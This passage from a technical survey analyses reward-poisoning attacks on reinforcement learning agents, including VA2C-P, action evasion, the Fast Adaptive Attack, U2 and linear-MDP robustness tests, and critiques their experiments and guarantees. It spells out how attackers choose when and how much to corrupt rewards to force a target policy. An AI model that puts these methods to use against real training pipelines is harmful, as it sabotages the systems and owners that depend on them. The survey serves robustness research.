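Computing the radius would require searching through all possible attacks. VA2C-P instead fixes the power, finds the best false rewards it can at that power, and calculates how far they would move the policy, averaged over the states in the batch. It then compares this shift with those it calculated for earlier batches. For example, an attacker that can corrupt 100 of 1,000 updates and has corrupted 40 of the first 400 has 60 left for the remaining 600. It therefore corrupts the next batch only if the shift is among the largest 10 per cent so far.

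Sun and colleagues found that the shifts shrink as training goes on, which is a problem for this rule. If they shrank steadily, each new shift would be the smallest yet, so the attacker would corrupt the first batch and then wait until its remaining budget covered every remaining update. It would use nearly all of its budget in the last tenth of training, when the agent is hardest to mislead. Real shifts fluctuate, so the rule won't fail this badly, but past shifts are a poor guide to which later shifts are large.

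The stability radius also comes with a guarantee. If the attack power is below the radius, the expected discounted return of the updated policy falls by at most

$$\frac{4\delta^2\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\delta A}{1-\gamma},$$

where $A$ is the largest advantage, in absolute value, of any action in any state. (The second term here is slightly looser than the original, which weights states by how often the policy visits them.) With the discount factor of 0.99 that Sun and colleagues use, the bound is about $6A$ for $\delta = 0.01$ and about $416A$ for $\delta = 0.1$. In CartPole, where each step earns 1, no policy has a discounted return above 100. If $A$ were only 1, the second bound would already exceed everything the agent could lose. The guarantee therefore says something useful only about very small changes to the policy.

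### What the two versions know

The white-box version of VA2C-P has access to the agent's algorithm and current network parameters, so it can simulate each update directly. The version that Sun and colleagues call black-box has no access to the parameters. It trains an imitation of the agent by running the agent's algorithm on the intercepted batches, so the attacker must know that algorithm. The imitation may respond differently from the real agent, since two networks that start from different parameters can learn different things from the same batch.

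Neither version of the attacker knows the environment's transitions or reward function, and neither may act in the environment itself. The attacker in Xu and colleagues' work knows equally little about the environment and doesn't know the learner's algorithm either.

### VA2C-P's own tests

Sun and colleagues attacked four policy-based learners: a basic policy-gradient method, PPO, A2C and ACKTR. The tasks ranged in difficulty from CartPole to Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. Each learner made 1,000 updates during training. The policy-gradient and PPO agents updated after every episode, while A2C and ACKTR updated after every 80 steps. The main tests used the white-box attacker.

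The experiments compared VA2C-P with two simpler attacks. The first corrupted randomly chosen batches in a random direction. The second, AC-P, calculated its false rewards as VA2C-P does but chose the batches at random. Both VA2C-P and AC-P lowered the agents' average reward more than random corruption did, and did more damage as the share of corrupted updates grew. VA2C-P beat AC-P in most cases. Since these two attacks differ only in timing, this is direct evidence that choosing when to attack helps, though not in every task.

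Random corruption had no consistent effect and sometimes helped the agent. With ACKTR in Hopper, the randomly attacked agent earned three times as much reward as the unattacked one. Sun and colleagues suggest that a false reward can lead an agent to a rewarding state it would otherwise have missed. The threefold gain also suggests that the unattacked agent had learned little in its 80,000 steps. Random corruption brought no such gain in Xu and colleagues' much longer Hopper tests. VA2C-P's results therefore concern agents early in learning, when their policies are probably easier to disrupt.

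Sun and colleagues extended VA2C-P to SAC, an off-policy algorithm that learns from a store of old experience, and report a large drop in reward, although Xu and colleagues say that VA2C-P works only against on-policy algorithms. The attacker in the SAC experiment could alter the minibatch that SAC drew from this store at every update, with $\epsilon = 0.6$. This requires deeper access than intercepting rewards on their way to the agent, and the attacker again does not choose when to attack.

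### Two comparisons on Swimmer

Xu and colleagues compared action evasion with the black-box version of VA2C-P, using PPO as the learner and Swimmer as the task. They ran both attacks in Sun and colleagues' published code, left the training and VA2C-P parts unchanged, and used VA2C-P's form of budget with $\epsilon = 1$. Action evasion followed its usual rule, except that it left the true reward unchanged whenever a penalty would have exceeded the budget. Training lasted 600 episodes of 1,000 steps. The score is the true reward per episode, averaged over all of training and then over ten runs, whereas their other tests used the agent's best policy.

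| Attack | Average episode reward | Loss compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.07 | |
| VA2C-P, black-box version | 25.49 | 15% |
| Action evasion, random policy | 14.75 | 51% |
| Action evasion, medium policy | 7.08 | 76% |
| Action evasion, expert policy | −2.16 | 107% |

Action evasion with a random policy did more than three times as much damage as VA2C-P, although its attacker knew less. It also took only 135.7 seconds to compute, or about 0.2 seconds per episode, compared with 7,049.5 seconds for VA2C-P, or about 12 per episode. Action evasion with the medium and expert policies did even more damage, but those policies require prior training in the environment, and VA2C-P does not.

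The difference in computing time follows from how the attacks work, so it should hold on other tasks, but the difference in damage may not. Xu and colleagues write the budget as "$K=1$", which taken literally would mean a single update in the whole run. They probably mean $C/K = 1$, the setting in their later targeted test, which lets the attacker corrupt every batch. In that case, VA2C-P's method of choosing batches has no effect, and the test compares only the false rewards.

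The budget was also very large for this task. The average reward range in Swimmer is 0.12 per step, and $\epsilon = 1$ allows a typical change of more than eight times that at every step. Reversing the sign of an average reward of 0.12 takes a change of only 0.24, so an attacker could probably have reversed every reward within the budget. VA2C-P, under the same limit, reduced the agent's reward by only 15 per cent. A poor imitation of the agent or a poor estimate of the new policy's value could explain this, but either would be a fault in this particular attack and wouldn't mean that knowing the algorithm is useless.

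The learner was weak. An average of 30 is low for a task in which good policies reach 120. An average over training is usually lower than a best score, but Xu and colleagues also say that this implementation of PPO learns less well than the one in their main tests. They don't report the spread between the ten runs.

Xu and Singh also ran a targeted version of this experiment, again using PPO in Swimmer and the published code. They describe VA2C-P as white-box in this setting. Both attackers could corrupt every batch, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, and the adaptive target attack used a penalty of 1. The adaptive target attack was about as effective as VA2C-P and ran about 50 times faster.

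The published code supported only target policies that output the same action in every state. Such a target is as easy to learn as any, because the agent can ignore what it observes. Two attacks that both teach it successfully may differ considerably on a policy that requires skill. The budget also hardly constrained the adaptive target attack. With a penalty of 1, the attack would reach the limit only if the agent's actions were typically about 0.5 away from the target action, which becomes unlikely once the agent starts to follow the target.

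Xu and Singh call the comparison unfair, because VA2C-P has more information and their own attack was built for a different budget. The comparison also favors their attack in one way, since researchers testing their own attack know how to set it up well. On one task and with one learner, the two experiments show that an attacker without inside knowledge of the learner can match or beat this informed attack when the budget is large. Neither experiment tests an attacker that can poison only a few batches, the situation for which Sun and colleagues designed VA2C-P.

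### Lowering rewards when the learner's estimates disagree

A more recent attack uses the learner's uncertainty directly. *When Critics Disagree* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) simulates a radio transmitter that shares a frequency band with a licensed user. Obstacles block the direct path to the receiver, so the signal must bounce off a panel of reflecting elements on a building. An SAC agent sets the transmitter's power, within a limit that protects the licensed user, and the phase shift of each reflecting element. Its reward is the data rate, $\log_2(1+\text{SNR})$, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio.

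SAC trains two networks, called critics, to estimate Q-values, and learns from the lower estimate to avoid overestimating them. At each step, the attacker calculates the gap between the two estimates, $\lvert Q_1(s,a) - Q_2(s,a)\rvert$, for the current state and action. If the gap is larger than 75 per cent of the last 200 gaps, the attacker subtracts a fixed $\delta$ from the reward with probability $p$. Tashman and Cherkaoui reason that a wide gap means the agent is unsure, so a false reward will affect its learning more.

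This attacker needs no knowledge of the environment but must read the outputs of both critics at every step. Tashman and Cherkaoui call this grey- or white-box access. Anyone who has it probably also has access to the training software, and might find it simpler to change the policy directly than to change rewards.

The parameters $p$ and $\delta$ set the attacker's budget, with no separate cap on the total. In one main comparison, $p$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 1.5. If about a quarter of steps qualify, the attacker alters about 12.5 per cent of rewards and lowers the average reward by about 0.19. Tashman and Cherkaoui describe the changes as minor, but a single change is large relative to the reward the agent can gain by learning. With six reflecting elements, aligning the phases instead of leaving them random raises the average signal power about fourfold. This adds roughly 2 to the reward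 when the signal is strong, and a penalty of 1.5 cancels most of that gain.

Over ten runs, a larger $\delta$ or a higher $p$ reduced the data rate further. Without an attack, an agent with 16 reflecting elements did substantially better than one with six, and the attack reduced this advantage. Tashman and Cherkaoui present these results as curves, without exact figures. They also call the plotted quantity the average rate in one place and the average reward in another, and don't make clear whether it includes the attacker's deductions. If it does, part of the decline comes from those deductions rather than from a lower data rate.

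The disagreement-guided attack did more damage than two other attacks. One was a periodic attack that altered the reward at every second step. The other was an exploration-triggered attack from earlier work, which acted when the agent's policy was most random, mainly early in training. The disagreement-guided attack altered only about a quarter as many rewards as the periodic attack, but the periodic attack's strength varied at random, so the total change to the rewards may not have differed by the same factor.

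The periodic attack is also a weak baseline. In a task that never ends, it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as uniform random corruption does when episodes have equal length. The disagreement-guided attack penalises some actions more than others. Critics tend to disagree about actions the agent has rarely tried, so the attack may work mainly by making unfamiliar actions look bad, which would discourage exploration. If so, an attacker who penalised unfamiliar actions without reading the critics might do nearly as well. Tashman and Cherkaoui cite action evasion and the adaptive target attack but test neither, although action evasion would have been the natural black-box baseline.

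The result might also be different with a more common discount factor. Tashman and Cherkaoui set the discount factor to 1 in a task that never ends, where the sum of future rewards is generally not finite. Unless the agent's reward normalisation subtracts the average reward, its critics' estimates would keep drifting, and the gap between them might reflect this drift more than uncertainty about the task.

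*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), also led by Tashman, uses a different trigger in a similar wireless setting. The attacker knows the environment and the agent's Q-learning algorithm. When the agent's estimated Q-value rises above a threshold, a sign that it is performing well, the attacker flips the reward's sign or multiplies the reward by a factor below 1. Once the attack pushes the estimate below the threshold, the agent receives true rewards again. This reduces the number of poisoned rewards but may let the agent recover repeatedly.

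### What timing and inside knowledge are worth

Theory gives a stronger reason than these experiments to expect knowledge of the learner to matter. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* shows that when the limit on each reward change is loose, an attacker who reacts to the agent's internal state can force a target policy in time polynomial in the problem's size, while a simple non-adaptive attack can take exponentially long. The result concerns small finite problems. It applies most clearly where the agent would take very long to reach some states unaided, which is also where the black-box attacks' assumption that the agent learns efficiently is weakest. The advantage could be much smaller in MountainCar or HalfCheetah, where ordinary agents learn well within the training run.

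An attacker may also be able to acquire knowledge it doesn't start with. U2, the attack in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, uses false rewards to make the early agents in a sequence explore every state and action. The attacker then uses the resulting data to plan the attack on later agents. U2 provably performs nearly as well as the best known white-box attack, but it requires memory and computing power that Xu and colleagues assume their attacker lacks.

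For deep learners, the best evidence on timing is still the comparison between VA2C-P and AC-P, in which attacking at well-chosen moments works better in most cases. It is harder to judge how much an attack gains from seeing inside the learner, because informed attacks have mostly been compared with random or periodic corruption, which action evasion also beats without inside knowledge. None of these papers reports a fair test, which would give action evasion and an informed attack the same small number of altered rewards and the same per-step bound, on several tasks and with learners that train to convergence.

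## How large the corruption must be in small finite problems

Showing that every attack below a certain budget fails requires a proof, because an experiment can only show that a particular attack worked within its budget. Such proofs are feasible when the agent can list its states and actions in a table. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* provides them for Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps one Q-value for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the Q-value for the action it just took part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random.

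The attacker in this paper is white-box, meaning it knows the environment and reads the agent's Q-table at every step. Any limit on what it can achieve therefore also applies to a black-box attacker.

### Four thresholds on the size of a change

The attacker chooses target actions for some states and may leave the others open. An attack is measured by the number of training steps at which a non-target action still has the highest Q-value in at least one of the chosen states. This measure ignores the total change to the rewards, and only the per-step bound $B$ limits the changes. An attack is feasible if the expected number of these steps stays finite however long training lasts, which means the agent eventually adopts the target actions for good.

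What the attacker can do depends on where $B$ lies relative to four thresholds.

| Per-step bound | Result |
|---|---|
| Below $\Delta_1$ | The agent ends up with the truly optimal policy, whatever the attacker does |
| Below $\Delta_2$ | The attacker can't make the agent keep the target actions, but may keep it from the optimal policy |
| Above $\Delta_3$ | A fixed attack succeeds, but the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of states |
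| Above $\Delta_4$ | An adaptive attack succeeds in a time that grows only polynomially, if there are few target states |

The paper calls fixed attacks non-adaptive, while adaptive attacks depend on the current Q-table. The theory does not establish whether any attack works between $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$.

### Deriving the impossibility threshold

If an attacker adds $B$ to every reward for ever, every Q-value rises by $B + \gamma B + \gamma^2 B + \dots = B/(1-\gamma)$. No attack with the same bound can raise an entry further in the long run, and the same holds for lowering it. After enough training, therefore,

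$$Q^*(s,a) - \frac{B}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; Q_t(s,a) \;\le\; Q^*(s,a) + \frac{B}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof compares the attacked agent with two hypothetical agents that take the same actions. One receives every reward raised by $B$, and the other receives every reward lowered by $B$. At each update, the attacked agent's entries stay between those of the hypothetical agents, whose entries converge to the two limits. The proof requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrink at a suitable pace.

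Take the earlier choice between R, which earns 1, and L, which earns 0.2, where neither affects what happens later. Let the task go on indefinitely with $\gamma = 0.9$. Always taking R is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so $Q^*(R) = 10$. Taking L once and R from then on is worth $0.2 + 0.9 \times 10$, so $Q^*(L) = 9.2$. Under attack, the entry for R eventually stays above $10 - 10B$ and the entry for L below $9.2 + 10B$. L can come first only if

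$$9.2 + 10B \ge 10 - 10B, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad B \ge 0.04.$$

An attacker with a smaller bound can't prevent the agent from settling on R. With many states, the same calculation gives

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a\neq\pi^*(s)} Q^*(s,a)\Big],$$

which depends on the state where the best action has the narrowest lead. For $\Delta_2$, the relevant state is the one where the best target action is furthest behind the best action overall. The two-action example has only one state, so both thresholds are 0.04.

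The true threshold in this example is ten times higher. To succeed at $B = 0.04$, the attacker would have to lower all the rewards that follow R and raise all those that follow L, but both actions lead to the same future. In the long run only the immediate false rewards can separate them. These are at least $1 - B$ for R and at most $0.2 + B$ for L, so the agent can't permanently prefer L unless $B$ is at least 0.4. The true threshold here is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times $\Delta_1$, a factor that would be 100 with the common discount factor of 0.99, so judging an environment by $\Delta_1$ may greatly understate how safe it is.

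The fixed attack behind $\Delta_3$ starts from the Q-table the attacker would like to see. In each target state, the attacker raises the true Q-values of the target actions by $B/(1+\gamma)$ and lowers those of the other actions by the same amount. It then uses the Bellman equation to work out which rewards would produce this table. These never differ from the true rewards by more than $B$, and the target actions come first whenever $B$ exceeds

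$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_{s}\,[g(s)]_+ ,$$

where $g(s)$ is the lead, in true Q-value, of the best non-target action over the best target action in target state $s$, and $[x]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. (The test that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose for a broader class of problems recovers $\Delta_3$, though not $\Delta_1$ or $\Delta_2$, as a special case.) In the two-action example $\Delta_3$ is 0.76. An attacker who subtracts slightly more than 0.4 from R's reward and adds as much to L's already succeeds, so this threshold is not tight either.

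### Why a fixed attack can be slow

The paper's main example is a row of five squares with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts next to the goal. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to move right everywhere except in the leftmost square, where it should keep walking into the wall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving right from the leftmost square has a value of 0.385, and walking into the wall has a value of 0.247. This difference of about 0.1385 gives $\Delta_1 = \Delta_2 = 0.0069$ and $\Delta_3 = 0.132$. $\Delta_4$ has no formula, and the researchers estimated it to be 1 by simulation.

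They ran the fixed attack with $B = 0.2$ against an agent that explores with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Over 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps, the attack took 9,430 steps on average to teach the full target policy. It is slow because the target policy moves right from the starting square, so the agent finishes most episodes in one step and almost never reaches the left-hand end. To get there, the agent has to move left several times before the episode ends, and it moves left only by exploring, about once in 20 steps. An agent that already follows the target everywhere else needs about 8,000 steps on average to reach the leftmost square for the first time, which accounts for most of the 9,430 steps. Each additional square multiplies this wait by roughly 19.

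The Fast Adaptive Attack gets round this by leading the agent to the left first. After each action it calculates how the Q-table is about to change, and adjusts the reward just enough to put the desired action on top. What counts as desired changes as the attack proceeds:

1. The attacker ranks the target states by their distance from the start, furthest first.
2. It teaches the agent to walk to the first state on the list, and then teaches the target action there.
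3. It moves on to the next state and chooses a route that leaves the earlier lessons intact.
4. Once the agent has learned every target action, the attacker only corrects relapses.

In the row of squares, the agent first learns to walk left and hit the wall. It then learns to move right from the other squares, in order, back to the start. With $B = 1$ this took 30.4 steps on average.

The polynomial-time guarantee holds only if the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. In the proof, each further target state can multiply the travelling time by the number of actions divided by $\varepsilon$, a factor of 20 here. The measured times grew only linearly with the length of the row, so the bound is pessimistic.

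Much of the gain seems to come from luring the agent to the right place rather than from reading its Q-table. An attacker who knew the map but couldn't see the table might do nearly as well by rewarding leftward moves for a few hundred steps and then switching to the final rule. The paper doesn't test such an attack. It falls between the paper's two categories because its rule changes with time but doesn't depend on the learner.

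### Letting deep reinforcement learning find the attack

Choosing false rewards over time is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and the researchers also tried solving it as one. The attacker observes the agent's last step and its entire Q-table, and its action is the change to the reward. Its penalty grows with the lead of non-target actions over target ones. The researchers trained the attacker with TD3, one of the deep learning algorithms that the black-box attacks target. Training took five million steps (5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each), so the attacker needs a simulated copy of the agent to practise on.

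On the five squares, the researchers compared attacks with $B$ set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. As $B$ grew, the best fixed attacks TD3 found improved only slightly, while adaptive attacks improved a great deal. At $B = 1$, TD3 started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and reduced its step count from 30.4 to 13, but at $B = 0.1$ adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. Adapting to the learner therefore helps only if the attacker can make large changes, and a change of 1 is ten times the ordinary penalty for a move.

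Every attack kept its cost far below 100,000 steps even at $B = 0.1$, which is less than $\Delta_3$. The researchers conclude that attacks can be feasible below the threshold. Finite runs can't fully establish this, because an attack is feasible only if the agent never abandons the target for good.

Without a good starting point, TD3 never taught the victim all the target actions on rows of six and twelve squares, or for either of two targets on a ten-by-ten grid. The researchers suspect that TD3's random exploration rarely reached the scattered target states, which would mean the attacker had the same exploration problem as the victim.

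The furthest-first rule also worked less well for one of the grid's two targets. The furthest square is the top-left corner. The hand-built Fast Adaptive Attack was already efficient for the target where the agent's path should begin in that corner. It took about 1,000 steps for the other target, where the corner lies in the middle of the path. Starting TD3 from this attack halved the number of steps.

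The paper's one test on a deep learner used a DQN that could already balance the CartPole pole for 200 steps. As the DQN kept training, an attack found by TD3 ruined its performance faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward did. Constant subtraction is a fair baseline because it turns each reward of 1 into −0.1, which makes dropping the pole early the best policy. However, to keep the attacker's input small, the researchers froze all but the last layer of the DQN, and the attacker could read that layer's parameters. Attacking a whole network this way would require a much larger input.

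### U2 and the learners it needs

The U2 attack, from *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, requires no prior knowledge of the environment or the learners, and sacrifices the first few learners to gather data. There are $L$ learners, each of which trains for $T$ steps in the same finite environment. The attack cost is the average, over all $L\,T$ steps, of the size of the reward change plus a fixed amount $\lambda$ if the agent did not take the target action.

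The guarantee depends on two assumptions about every learner. The number of clearly suboptimal actions it takes must grow more slowly than $T$, and with probability at least $1-\beta$ it must find a policy within $\alpha$ of the best. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be small. With 20 states and 4 actions, $\beta$ must be below 1/640. If some policy spends only 1 per cent of its time in some state, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0035, on a scale where a policy's value is its average reward per step. The attacker doesn't need to know $\alpha$ or $\beta$, but U2 takes the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and the noise level of the rewards as inputs.

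The theory also assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state. The row of five squares breaks this assumption, because an agent that always moves right never visits the squares to the left of the start. The Q-learner from that example also breaks the first assumption, because it never stops choosing at random at one step in ten. The results for U2 therefore don't apply to the tasks where fixed attacks on Q-learning were slowest.

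To gather data, U2 replaces every reward of the early learners with 0 or 1, chosen with equal probability. All policies are then equally good, but a learner that reliably finds good policies in any environment must still explore, because it has to be able to detect whether one action has a slightly higher average reward. Detecting such a small difference takes many samples, so the learner has to try every action in every state many times. The proof derives a minimum number of visits by comparing these random rewards with two alternatives, in which a single action's average reward is slightly higher or slightly lower. A learner that tried that action too rarely would behave similarly in both alternatives, and would be wrong too often in one of them.

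A more accurate learner must explore more, which gives the attacker more data. But with $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 0.0001$ and a state occupied at least 1 per cent of the time, the guaranteed minimum is only about five visits per learner to a given action, with a probability of 90 per cent. Learners designed to explore would probably make many more visits. Deep learners have no such guaranteed minimum, and one that settles early on a policy might give the attacker little information.

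**Allowing for uncertainty.** Throughout this stage the attacker records the true rewards and next states. From these it builds a confidence set, which contains every environment compatible with the data. It then looks for one penalty that works in all of them. For a known environment, the smallest sufficient penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Delta^*(s,a) = \Big[\,Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a) - V^{\pi^\dagger}(s) + \frac{\epsilon}{\mu(s)}\Big]_+ .$$

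The first two terms are what the agent gains by departing from the target once. The third is a safety margin that makes every other policy worse than the target by at least $\epsilon$. The margin is larger in states the agent rarely visits, because $\mu(s)$ is the share of time that a policy spends in $s$ if it departs from the target only there. U2 uses the highest plausible value for the first term and the lowest plausible values for $V^{\pi^\dagger}$ and $\mu$. The result is at least as large as the penalty needed in any environment in the set, including the true one.

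Suppose a learner makes a single choice between R and L, and the attacker wants it to prefer L by a margin of 0.1. An attacker who knows the rewards subtracts 0.9 from R. An attacker who can only infer from data that R earns between 0.95 and 1.05 and L between 0.15 and 0.25 subtracts $1.05 - 0.15 + 0.1 = 1$. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and there are 10,000 learners, U2's formula requires about 11,000 visits to each action to get intervals this narrow with a failure probability of 5 per cent. If each learner visits each action five times, collecting this data would use up 2,200 learners.

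The attacker sets a tolerance $m$ and explores until it is certain that its penalty exceeds the white-box penalty by no more than $m$ anywhere. Halving a small $m$ roughly quadruples the proof's limit on the number of learners used for exploration. The remaining learners then train with this penalty fixed and receive true rewards for target actions.

### What the guarantee compares

Let $N$ be the largest number of suboptimal steps that the learner assumption allows. With high probability, the white-box attack costs at most $(\lVert\Delta^*\rVert_\infty + \lambda)\,N/T$ per step, where $\lVert\Delta^*\rVert_\infty$ is its largest penalty. The bound for U2 is

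$$\frac{k_0}{L}\,c \;+\; \big(\lVert\Delta^*\rVert_\infty + \lambda + m\big)\frac{N}{T},$$

where $k_0$ is the most learners that exploration can use up and $c$ bounds the cost per step while exploring.

Suppose the largest white-box penalty is 2, $\lambda$ is 1, $m$ is 0.1, and learners depart from the target in 5 per cent of steps. The white-box bound is then 0.15 per step, and the second part of U2's bound is 0.155. If exploration uses 100 of 10,000 learners and $c$ is 9, a realistic figure when rewards are noisy, the first part adds 0.09. Exploration therefore accounts for most of the extra corruption, but it matters less as the sequence gets longer because $k_0$ grows only with the logarithm of $L$.

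The white-box attack in this comparison is fixed, and it is optimal in that no other fixed attack that leaves the target rewards unchanged can use a smaller penalty. An adaptive attack might teach the target faster, so the result doesn't show that a black-box attacker can do almost as well as any white-box attacker. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test U2 in experiments.

### Attacking a single learner

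U2 doesn't work against a single learner, because no learner would be left to attack once U2 had finished exploring. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents an attacker that can attack while it is still learning. It estimates the rewards during training but doesn't try to learn the transitions. Whenever the agent departs from the target, the attacker gives it a reward so low that even the best possible future rewards could not make up for it.

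In the ten-step example with L as the target, suppose the attacker has already determined both rewards. If the agent takes R at the first step, the attacker allows for R leading to nine more rewards of 1 and L leading to nine of 0.2, so it replaces R's reward with slightly less than $0.2 - 9 \times 0.8 = -7$. A reward just below 0.2 would have been enough because both actions lead to the same future, but the attacker would have to learn the transitions to know that.

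The individual changes to the rewards are large, but their total stays small. If a learner's accumulated loss against the best policy grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$ in any fixed environment, so does the total change, apart from logarithmic factors. The attack depends on the attacker being able to set a reward to any number. For U2, by comparison, the total change is proportional to $T$, because its exploration replaces every reward for whole training runs.

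In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) consider an attacker that can alter both the rewards and the next states that the agent records. The attacker doesn't know the transition probabilities or the learning algorithm, but it must know which states can follow each action.

The attacker keeps three tables: the Q-values it wants the agent to learn, the false rewards, and the probability of replacing each next state with a random reachable one. It aims to keep the changes small while making the target action's Q-value exceed every other action's by a set margin. It can't calculate the solution without the transition probabilities, so after each batch of data it uses the observed next states to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust each table, and takes a small step. A plain version of this method would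 give biased estimates, because the gradient of a squared average involves the product of two averages, which can't be estimated without bias from a single observed next state. The attack avoids this by treating the false rewards as the solution of a smaller problem nested inside the main one.

One experiment tested the method on a Q-learner in a small maze. Each move gives a reward of −1, grey squares give −5, moving down into the destination gives 10, and the agent stays where it is 70 per cent of the time. An unattacked agent starts by moving right, while the target policy goes down through the grey squares. In five repeated runs, the attacked agent learned to prefer moving down from the start, by the intended margin of 1. The attack raised the reward for moving down and lowered the reward for moving right. When tampering with next states was penalised more heavily, the attacker changed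 the rewards more.

The test leaves out the hard part of online learning because, in every round, the agent received one new step for every action in every state. The agent therefore never had to explore, and the attacker never lacked data. Li and colleagues describe U2 and the penalty attack of Xu and Singh as heuristic but do not compare their own method with either. They leave the analysis of their method's convergence to later work.

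Their measure of corruption also suits a different purpose, because it adds up squared changes over the entries of the reward table, however often the agent uses each one. To put L ahead of R by 1, the attacker has to change the difference between their rewards by 1.8. The sum of squares is smallest if the attacker adds 0.9 to L and subtracts 0.9 from R. If the agent takes L at 95 per cent of steps, this changes its reward by 0.9 at every step, whereas subtracting 1.8 from R alone would change it by an average of only 0.09 per step.

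### What a fixed penalty saves and what it loses

The attacks of Xu and colleagues and of Xu and Singh skip the learning stage. They choose a penalty before training and keep it.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Victims | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| U2 | Rewards and transitions | A long sequence | Calculated, sufficient with high probability |
| Rangi and colleagues | Rewards | One | Calculated, often far more than needed |
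| Li and colleagues | Adjustments from samples | One | Adjusted during training, no proof that it suffices |
| Fixed penalty | Nothing | One | Guessed |

An attacker with a fixed penalty can start at the first step of the first training run, without spending whole runs on exploration, but it has no assurance that the penalty is large enough. The theorems for fixed penalties assume that it is, whereas U2 calculates a sufficient penalty from data. In the earlier example where a single R brings a delayed bonus of 10, a penalty of 2 failed. An attacker who had first recorded what happens after R would have seen the bonus and set the penalty above 10.8.

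Both kinds of attack still need a learner that seldom takes clearly suboptimal actions. U2's calculations determine how large the penalty should be, but they can't ensure that the agent learns this well.

An attacker that doesn't know the right penalty can guess high instead of exploring to find it. Which approach changes the rewards less depends on the number of victims. In the earlier example of a single choice between R and L, a penalty of 0.9 is enough. If agents take R at 5 per cent of steps, a tenfold overestimate of 9 changes the reward by 0.45 per step on average. U2 explores by replacing the rewards with coin flips, which changes them by 0.5 per step. If it explores with 100 of 1,000 learners and then uses a penalty of 1 on the other 900, the average change across all 1,000 is about 0.095 per step, much less than with the overestimate. With only 100 learners, U2 would explore with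 all of them, changing their rewards by 0.5 per step, and never start its attack.

The calculation assumes a problem small enough for U2, which counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. A walking robot almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles and speeds, so nearly all of these counts would stay at zero or one. A fixed penalty requires only the current action and the one the target policy would have taken, so an attacker can use it on the robot without first building a model.

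## Targets that cannot be reached cheaply: the linear MDP test

An attacker can use a fixed penalty to make departures from the target policy look bad while leaving the true rewards for target actions unchanged. This is easy when the agent stores its estimates in a table, because each action in each state has its own entry. An agent that generalises is harder to mislead, since the true rewards for the target actions also affect its estimates for other actions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that, as a result, an attacker cannot reach some targets without falsifying rewards throughout training. They call this property intrinsic robustness and propose a test for it.

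### Linear MDPs, regret and cheap attacks

The test applies to linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a feature map $\phi$ describes each action in each state by $d$ numbers, and both the rewards and the transitions depend linearly on these numbers:

$$r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta_h, \qquad \mathcal{P}_h(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\, \mathcal{P}_h^{(i)}(s').$$

Here $h$ is the step within an episode of $H$ steps, $\theta_h$ holds the reward weights for that step, and the $\mathcal{P}_h^{(i)}$ are $d$ fixed distributions over next states. The features can be a complicated function of the state and action. A tabular MDP is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) proves that in a linear MDP the Q-values of any policy are linear in the features, so a learner needs only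 $d$ weights per step, however many states there are.

An agent's regret is the total reward it misses during training by not following the best policy from the start. A no-regret learner has regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes $T$, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Similarly, an attack is cheap if its total budget $C$ grows more slowly than $T$. A budget of $\sqrt{T}$ qualifies, since it averages 0.01 per episode over 10,000 episodes and 0.001 over a million. The bound for the adaptive target attack does not guarantee that the attack is cheap, because it allows the agent to depart from the target at a fixed share of steps however long training runs.

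A target policy is attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some cheap attack makes the learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes. It is intrinsically robust if, for at least one no-regret learner, no cheap attack can do this.

### The optimisation problem

The attacker looks for false reward weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that leave the rewards on the target's path unchanged and make every other action worse by as wide a gap $\epsilon$ as possible:

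$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon \quad \text{subject to}\quad
& Q^\dagger_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge \epsilon + Q^\dagger_h(s,a) \quad \text{for all } a \neq \pi^\dagger(s),\\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\\
& \lVert\theta_h^\dagger\rVert_2 \le \sqrt d .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two conditions apply at every step to every state the target policy can visit at that step. $Q^\dagger_h(s,a)$ is the total false reward from taking action $a$ once and following the target afterwards. The second condition keeps the attack small, because the attacker changes no rewards while the agent follows the target. The third limits the size of the false weights. According to the theorem, the target is attackable if $\epsilon^*$ is positive and intrinsically robust if it is zero or negative. With finitely many states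 and actions, standard software can solve the problem, since $Q^\dagger$ depends linearly on the false weights.

### One-step examples

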